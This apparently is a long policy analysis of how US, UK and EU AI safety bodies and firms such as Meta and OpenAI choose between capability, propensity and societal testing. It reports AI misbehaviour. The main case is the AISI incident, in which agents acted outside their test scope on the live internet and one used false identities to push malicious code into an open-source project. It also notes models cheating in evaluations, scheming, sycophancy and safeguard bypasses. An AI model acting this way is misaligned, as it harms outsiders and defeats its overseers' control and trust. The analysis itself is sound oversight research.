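The evaluation tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. It tested Kimi K3 as it was and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The results therefore showed readers that a Chinese model's safeguards had failed, but not how well the American models' safeguards worked. Six weeks earlier, Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

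The choice of subject could mean the halt had an exception for rivals. It could also reflect urgency, since Moonshot planned to release the model's weights by July 27 and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. A warning four days beforehand was useful to defenders, whatever else the government hoped to gain from it. The UK's involvement may also have made it easier to publish the warning.

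NIST was involved in two other public testing projects. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July it launched a separate platform that grades models' performance in selected areas, using data withheld from developers. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions, developed with the centre, about chemistry that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly.

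DualChem also produced a propensity finding. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous, and were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. So the centre still helps to build tests that include behaviour, but a private partner published this test, which is different from a government report on a named American model.

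The centre itself had not resumed publishing by November 8, 2026, when AP released *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The original official explanation for the halt was that agencies were still carrying out the June order. They finished the testing framework at the start of August, and Congress began asking about the missing reports that month. The halt in reports on American models therefore continued for at least three months after the explanation stopped applying.

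The centre had also become weaker. In April the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, so it would struggle to test for much more than it does now, even if officials wanted it to. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

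### The White House Accord and the state laws

On September 29, after a summer of accidents with AI agents, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no legal force, but the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

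An auditor could examine behaviour as well as capability, so the accord could widen testing more than the June order did. But the company chooses how to carry out its promises, and the administration has not said how it will check them, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that letting laboratories police their own models weakens independent checks, as 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë* reports.

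State laws are binding but focus on catastrophes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act also covers mass casualties and enormous financial losses.

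California's list does include some propensities, since a model that escapes control has acted in a certain way, not just shown that it can. Developers there must also report cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Neither act would cover a chatbot that worsens many users' depression.

### Does security testing have to be secret?

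There is a good argument for a government to put dangerous capabilities first. To judge whether a model's advice would help somebody build a weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult. Much of that knowledge is classified, as are some methods for attacking computer networks. A university can study flattery or bias without a security clearance, so a small government centre should arguably spend its money on what nobody else can do. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, also supports the Action Plan's work on weapons risks, because it thinks that giving the government the staff, expertise and authority to guard against those risks should be a bipartisan priority.

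Secrecy can also make a test more accurate. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn tests that circulate widely, and he wants governments to have their own tests. OpenAI found the same problem with SWE-bench Verified, parts of which models could recite from memory.

These arguments justify keeping the questions secret, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the results, because nobody can learn to build a weapon from a score. CAISI published Kimi K3's hacking scores without releasing a usable attack. Some details need protection, such as an unfixed flaw or a reliable way around a safeguard, but a government can leave those out of a report.

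The argument about specialised knowledge also assumes that outsiders can do the rest of the testing, but they often can't, because few of them get access to a model before its release. The White House has sometimes narrowed that access further. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior official's reason was that "they're American companies".

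In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, accepts that much of the testing must be classified but objects to who controls it. Under the June order, the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model has reached it. The federation argues that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

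The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as independent assessors. These centres already hold government contracts, have secure buildings and are allowed to do little outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for a "trusted partner", because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the order doesn't define who qualifies for it.

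Both proposals would make the process harder to abuse and slow it only modestly. But the assessors would depend on the Defense Department for funding, and the NSA is part of that department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They would also be checking a cyber benchmark, so they could tell the NSA that it had measured a model's hacking skill badly, but under the order as written they would have no reason to ask how the model behaves when nobody has told it to hack.

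## The UK institute and the EU code: mandates that reach beyond capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also works under a national-security mandate, but unlike its American counterpart it has kept publishing results about American models, including unflattering ones about their behaviour. The European Union's written rules go further. EU law identifies the riskiest models mainly by capability, but under the EU's code of practice developers should also examine the models' tendencies and effects on society.

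### The renaming of February 2025

The institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked it to study weapons and loss of control, as well as some societal questions, such as whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services.

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and states that the institute will "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true only if the institute had never done much on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, came close to claiming this when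 he said its focus had been on security from the start.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He added that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance.

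The growth in capabilities is the kind of reason the priority explanation predicts, but it justifies more work on security without justifying an end to work on bias. Handing bias to another team could have justified ending that work, but the Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people developing remedies for bias, which is different from testing the newest models for it before release. AISI had early access to those models and was better placed to test them.

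The timing suggests political pressure. Earlier that week, the UK and the US had refused to sign the Paris AI Action Summit's declaration, and US Vice President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) interprets the new mission as part of a British strategy of following President Trump, but cites nobody in government who said so. Kyle also had a domestic motive. He presented the change as a way to raise confidence in AI and speed its adoption, and on the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

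Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the UK institute and now risked leaving them unaddressed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticised the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of AI.

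### What the institute has studied since

Meyer thought the renamed institute would no longer monitor societal risks, and that it no longer seemed to focus on AI running out of control. He was apparently right about bias but wrong about most of the rest.

About a dozen of the posts that AISI published on its blog between January and October 2026 report what models can do, mostly in hacking. Eight concern how models behave, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whether chatbots admit to being AI when asked, sabotage of safety research and cheating in tests. Two more examine how people use AI, one through an analysis of 177,000 tools built for AI agents and the other through a pilot study of workers' productivity. No post title since the renaming mentions bias or discrimination.

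A count of blog posts is a crude measure of effort, since one post may describe a week's work and another a year's. It probably also understates the work on weapons and hacking. AISI says in its research agenda that it cannot publish its methods and objectives in full because the work is sensitive.

AISI described its tests of Claude models for misalignment in November 2025, and its tests for sabotage in April 2026. On July 21 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, a week before it discovered that agents had attacked real people and organisations during one of its own tests. Embarrassment over that incident can't explain research that came before it. Kyle had also given a reason for such research well before the incident, when his letter cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come "from the models themselves". The institute's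 propensity work therefore fits the priority explanation better than the renaming does.

Ministers have been slower to describe the institute this way. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a March question about research on models' ability to evade human control and their propensity for misaligned actions. AI minister Kanishka Narayan began his answer by saying AISI works with developers "to measure the capabilities of advanced AI".

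The institute also has a Societal Impacts team. AISI's *Research Engineer*, a recruitment notice from June 2026, lists the team's subjects as crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving something away). Psychological wellbeing doesn't fit under security as easily as crime and social engineering do, but AISI has studied it through surveys and large randomised trials. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day.

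### Can AI out-persuade an expert?

The institute's largest recent study of influence on people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the University of Oxford and two other universities. It was first released in June 2026 and later extended. The researchers ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

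In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI model or a human who tried to change their mind. In the first experiment, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it, both in percentage points.

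| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The final row uses AI's result in the coaching experiment alone, which was slightly better than its average.

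The researchers let the debaters choose the policy statements, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

Speed and volume seem to explain the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

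The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

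Although the study involves real people and a social risk, it is mainly a capability evaluation. The researchers told the models to persuade and gave them the strategy that had worked best in earlier research, which is elicitation. The study doesn't test whether a chatbot would try to change a user's politics without being told to, and it doesn't measure AI's influence on an election, where campaigns have to get voters' attention first. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a paid study may not spend 14 minutes in such a conversation. Even research on societal risks can therefore favour capability testing, in part because persuasion under instruction is much easier to measure than a change in public opinion.

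### The incident in 122 test runs

The test that led to AISI's incident report began as a comparison of two simulated networks for measuring hacking skill. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. The 19 unsanctioned actions took place on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
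| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had been the only protection.

The runs weren't independent, so they don't show that Mythos 5 does this about a fifth of the time. One agent left public messages and accounts behind, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. Other agents behaved similarly with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the only cause.

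The capability test created the conditions for this behaviour. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see their full capability. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In the terms Voudouris and colleagues use, AISI had observed a propensity in one unusual situation. Its later supply-chain test measured that propensity better because it varied the instructions.

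AISI published its account on August 4, a week after its security staff noticed unusual data transfers. The account reflected badly on the institute, whose monitoring had missed activity that began on July 25, and on Anthropic and OpenAI, which give AISI access to their models voluntarily. An institute that cared mainly about its reputation or its relations with developers would have had reasons to publish less. But AISI had already notified affected users and GitHub, where some of the activity took place, so the story might have come out anyway. Its further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did is harder to explain as damage control, because AISI published it in October, after most of the news coverage.

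### Money for societal research

Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, and AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. These public figures are totals, so they don't show how the institute divides its resources among the three kinds of evaluation. Grants show this somewhat more clearly.

The institute opened its Systemic AI Safety Grants in October 2024, before the renaming, to study risks in the places where people use AI. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 groups applied, outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, and AISI chose 20 after another panel assessed them. Each project could receive up to £200,000, for a total of at most £4 million. Their topics include oversight of language models in clinics, AI agents in judicial decisions, disinformation during security incidents and the effects of AI at work.

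None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination, although Meyer reports that AISI had invited applications on societal bias. AISI announced its selection seven weeks after the renaming. It may have avoided the subject or received stronger applications on others.

The first grant fund created under the new name, the £5 million Challenge Fund, covers societal resilience as well as safeguards, control and alignment, according to Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*. The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which had £27 million from AISI and its partners by February 2026 and is funding 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended. Much of the research these grants pay for may involve no testing, but the grants show that the institute's outside spending does not go mainly to measuring capabilities.

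The government has since put some societal and behavioural work in other bodies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards, and £23 million over three years for a separate AI Economics Institute that studies jobs, productivity and living standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. AISI's budget alone therefore understates how much the UK spends on studying AI's effect on employment. These announcements include no comparable new money for studying discrimination.

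### Capability, propensity and society in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also designate a model after considering other criteria, including its number of business users, but a tendency to deceive people does not by itself bring a model into the class.

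Once a model is in the class, its developer has broader duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk to include effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter names propensities as a source of systemic risk, separately from capabilities. The examples include "misalignment with human intent", "discriminatory bias" and a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. The chapter also names four risks that every signatory must assess:

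- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyberattack
- harmful manipulation, which it describes as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs"

This is broader than the American mandate, but developers can still concentrate on capability. The code calls for evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are the tools and access that a model has. The words "and/or" let a developer choose which of the four to evaluate. Developers must use capabilities to define the risk levels that trigger safeguards, and may also use propensities. The code keeps the basic design of the companies' own safety frameworks.

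A developer could also meet much of its duty on manipulation with an experiment like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues. The Commission would then learn how persuasive the model can be, but little about how often it manipulates people in ordinary use.

### The dispute over discrimination

Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that developers would have to address. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider, along with other threats to fundamental rights and society.

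Technology companies and their trade associations had asked the experts not to go beyond the Act. Their best-known complaints were about copyright and compulsory outside testing, so this request is not evidence that they asked for discrimination to be moved. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that model developers had privileged access to the drafting process.

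Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested to the Commission that a voluntary code should not narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology also objected to treating risks to fundamental rights as optional.

The Act gives each side some support. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, and a much weaker model can discriminate against job applicants just as easily. That favours the shorter list, for a reason unrelated to commercial pressure. However, the Act's introductory text mentions "harmful bias and discrimination" in discussing systemic risks, so lawmakers evidently did not think the definition excluded them. A discriminatory model can also do far more harm when millions of people use it.

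The final code is a compromise. Developers must always assess the risks of cyberattack and biological weapons. They must also consider a wide range of other harms, including discrimination and damage to mental health, the environment and democratic processes, but they have to assess these only if they decide that their model poses a systemic risk of that kind. A company that would rather not measure bias therefore has an incentive to conclude that the risk isn't systemic.

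### Signatories and enforcement

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This fine is a real version of the penalty for not testing in the invented payoff example, but it gives a firm less reason to test for discrimination if it has already decided that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

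Enforcement may also improve testing without making the results public. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but they have to publish only a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could add a propensity test after questions from the office, and outsiders might never see the results.

The published evidence that the code has changed testing is weak. Reuel and colleagues found a jump in bias reporting in the third quarter of 2025, just as companies were signing, but it rests on few models, and they did not compare signatories with other developers. Their count also leaves out deception and manipulation. GPT-6 Astra's system card does cover deception, but researchers were already reporting scheming by OpenAI's o1 in 2024, before the code existed. A fairer test would compare the same companies' reports before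 and after they signed, use Meta's reports as a control, and count propensity tests separately from capability tests.

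## Findings about users and jobs: Meta and OpenAI

Meta and OpenAI have both studied how their products affect users, and both have been sued over harm to those users. Their research is a good test of the pressure explanation because a bad result hurts the product. Companies have a reputational reason to avoid such research, as some developers told Reuel and colleagues, and they may also have a legal one.

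The evidence about Meta is much fuller, but it concerns Facebook and Instagram, not AI models. It can show what one technology company did when its own research found harm, though AI developers may behave differently.

### How research becomes evidence

In the United States, people who sue a company can demand its relevant internal documents, including studies, slides, emails and chat messages, through a process called discovery. The company can withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, but it generally can't withhold an ordinary product study just by copying a lawyer on it.

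These documents may prove that the company knew of a harm, which can raise its liability in several ways:

- A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. If its own researchers had found the harm, it can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it.
- Consumer protection laws forbid deceptive statements. A public reassurance is easier to prove deceptive if it contradicts the company's own research.
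- Courts can add punitive damages to the money that compensates the victim. California allows them for malice, oppression or fraud, and a company that knew of a danger and ignored it may meet that standard.

An executive who understands this has a reason to avoid commissioning a study, to stop one early or to keep its results out of writing.

A manufacturer's duty to test its products and warn of their dangers creates the opposite incentive. Courts ask what a company knew or should have known, so a company that never looked can still be liable for a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed. Juries may also dislike ignorance that seems deliberate. In August 2026, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company's attitude to users under 13 was "don't ask, don't tell" (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer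 testifies*).

Plaintiffs use similar arguments against OpenAI. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers for a ChatGPT user allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week. Eight states sued in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled users about the adequacy of its testing, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. These are only allegations, but lawyers can evidently use missing tests as well as bad results against a company.

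Which pressure is stronger depends partly on the cost of fixing the product. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of being harmful. For a harmful product, the company expects to pay 40 in damages if it never studied the question, 100 if it found the harm and did nothing, and 10 if it found the harm and repaired the product. The table uses these invented numbers to show the average cost of each choice, excluding the cost of the study.

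| Choice | Repair costs 20 | Repair costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study the harm | 20 | 20 |
| Study it and repair the product if necessary | 15 | 25 |
| Study it and do nothing | 50 | 50 |

A company saves money by looking for a harm that is cheap to fix, but would rather not know about one that is expensive to fix. Legal risk should therefore discourage research most when the harm comes from something the company doesn't want to change.

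### Project Mercury

In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that lawyers obtained in discovery. US school districts suing Meta and other platforms relied on these documents in filings that became public without redactions in November 2025, as Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reported.

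In a deactivation study, researchers have some people stop using a service. In an ordinary survey, heavy users may be unhappier because unhappy people spend more time online. If researchers choose at random who stops, and those people then feel better than the people who keep using it, earlier unhappiness can't explain the difference.

The school districts allege that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the findings. They also allege that the company privately blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about it, although at least one of its researchers defended them.

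Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted in Legal Reader, gave a different account. He said Mercury was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome expectation effects. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after a week away because they expect to. Stone said Meta stopped the study because the pilot failed to solve this problem.

The objection is serious because nobody can leave Facebook without knowing it, so researchers can't disguise the treatment with a placebo as they could in a drug trial. But every deactivation study has this problem, and Meta cooperated in a much larger one the same year. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) compared people who left one of the platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only the first week. A combined score for happiness,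 depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Both effects were small. The larger one would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile.

The larger study weakens both sides' accounts. Meta helped outside academics reach a result in the same direction as Mercury's, so it didn't suppress every finding of this kind. It also evidently thought such experiments were worth running despite expectation effects. But Meta controlled Mercury itself, whereas it had agreed not to control what the academics published.

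The documents quoted in the lawsuit don't show whether Meta stopped Mercury because of its flaws or its result. The plaintiffs chose the quotations, and Meta may have had both reasons.

### Internal research in the 2026 trials

Meta's own research was important evidence in social media cases that several courts heard in 2026. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google to blame for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used their apps compulsively as a child. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. The jurors' belief that executives had known about the danger contributed to the punitive damages, which doubled the award.

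Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes the record behind the verdict, which came from whistleblowers and earlier discovery. It includes a 2019 presentation in which Meta staff wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another study, of more than 50,000 people in 10 countries, found that 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram. In May 2021, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, publicly called the app's effects on teenagers' mental health "quite small". Most of this research consisted of surveys and focus groups, which are weaker evidence of cause than experiments but could still show what the company had learned from its users.

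A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before, after a trial of nearly seven weeks. Meta was accused of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation and mental health. Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reports that jurors agreed the company had made false or misleading statements. They counted thousands of violations, each of which added to the penalty.

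In Tennessee, a former Meta researcher accused the company of suppressing and interfering with internal research (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*). Jurors also saw a chat message in which an employee named Wynter compared a discussion to a tobacco company's strategy meeting. He said in a deposition that he had probably been trying to guilt his manager into providing engineers for research on reducing harmful content (MLex, 2026). If so, the message was partly an attempt to get more research done, and it may not accurately describe what Meta decided, even if jurors found it persuasive.

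The largest case, in Oakland, began with lawsuits by 29 states in 2023. Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies showed much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company admitted publicly. The states also showed the jury a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers had redacted critical teen safety information before it reached Mosseri, according to MLex (2026). This chat is the closest the Meta record comes to direct evidence that legal caution interfered with research. If the complaint was accurate, the lawyers limited what Meta's own decision-makers learned, as well as what the public learned.

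Meta denied the states' allegations but agreed on August 26 to pay $17 billion over 10 years in a proposed settlement with 47 states. The total is about 8% of its 2025 revenue. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that 30% of the money depends on whether YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and together pay the same amount.

The settlement would also require Meta to let an independent auditor assess how well its new safety features work. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the auditor would have wide access to information and could speak directly to the states' attorneys general. A court order would bar Meta from making misleading statements about the features.

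The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that AI companies may become less willing to study harm to users if they see the studies as legal liabilities. They could also draw a different lesson, because the juries held Meta liable for how it designed its products and what it told the public. If Meta had published its findings and acted on them, the New Mexico jury would have had much less to punish. Meta would also have had to change features that kept people on the apps, which is the expensive repair in the table above.

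### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Legal risk gave OpenAI a reason to withhold unwelcome findings about mental health in the autumn of 2025. In August, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that on September 2, OpenAI announced 120 days of work on protections for teenagers and people in distress, with advice from more than 90 physicians. Nine days later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they measured, tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025).

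On October 27, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of users who showed signs of a crisis in a given week. The Decoder converted the percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
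| Emotional dependence on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI called the estimates rough and said the categories overlapped, so the rows can't be added to get the total number of people in crisis. The first two rows also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already suicidal, and a good answer may help them. To measure ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use it, as a deactivation study does.

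The same post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), reported a propensity result. After working with more than 170 mental health experts, the company had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. These reductions are relative, so if 10 in 100 sensitive conversations had gone badly before, between 2 and 3.5 in 100 still would.

On November 6, ten days after the estimates appeared, two legal organisations filed seven more lawsuits, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). The estimates probably didn't cause these suits, which must have taken longer than ten days to prepare. In its reply to the Raine family, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's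 death and had told him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI also faced dozens of private suits by then, and compares the states' approach to the consumer protection cases against Meta. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users were among the best in the industry.

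OpenAI published figures on suicide while the Raine family was suing it over a suicide, so legal risk does not always keep companies from publishing such findings. The company said it wanted to explain its improvements and how well they were working. Legal and political pressure probably contributed too. The Raine case had already made the problem public, and the FTC had asked how companies measured such problems. A company accused of carelessness can also benefit from showing that it consulted doctors and improved its product.

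Legal risk may have affected how OpenAI disclosed its findings more than whether it disclosed them. The company released its estimates of distressed users together with evidence of improvement. Its problem was also cheaper to fix than Meta's, since it could retrain a model to respond better to a suicidal user without redesigning its whole business. Reducing emotional dependence could be more expensive, because dependent users are likely to be frequent users.

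OpenAI had published less flattering research before the Raine family sued, despite the risk of embarrassment. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a trial in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned features such as voice or text, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

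Such openness does carry legal risk, because plaintiffs can use published findings as evidence of what a company knew without waiting for discovery. The lawyers in the Lines case quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote this in 2025 to explain why it had withdrawn an update.

### The dispute over research on jobs

In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team (beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the article's opening). One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between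 serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. According to Briefly's summary, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had told staff that OpenAI should act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. Taking responsibility could mean finding solutions to job losses as well as documenting them, but it could also justify delaying a bad finding until the company has a solution to announce.

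The company's reply addressed the amount and range of its research, but Cunningham had complained about the research's independence. Both could be accurate, since a team can grow and cover more topics while managers discourage one kind of conclusion. No specific suppressed paper has emerged from these accounts, so the case for suppression is weaker than it would be with a document like the one describing Mercury's result.

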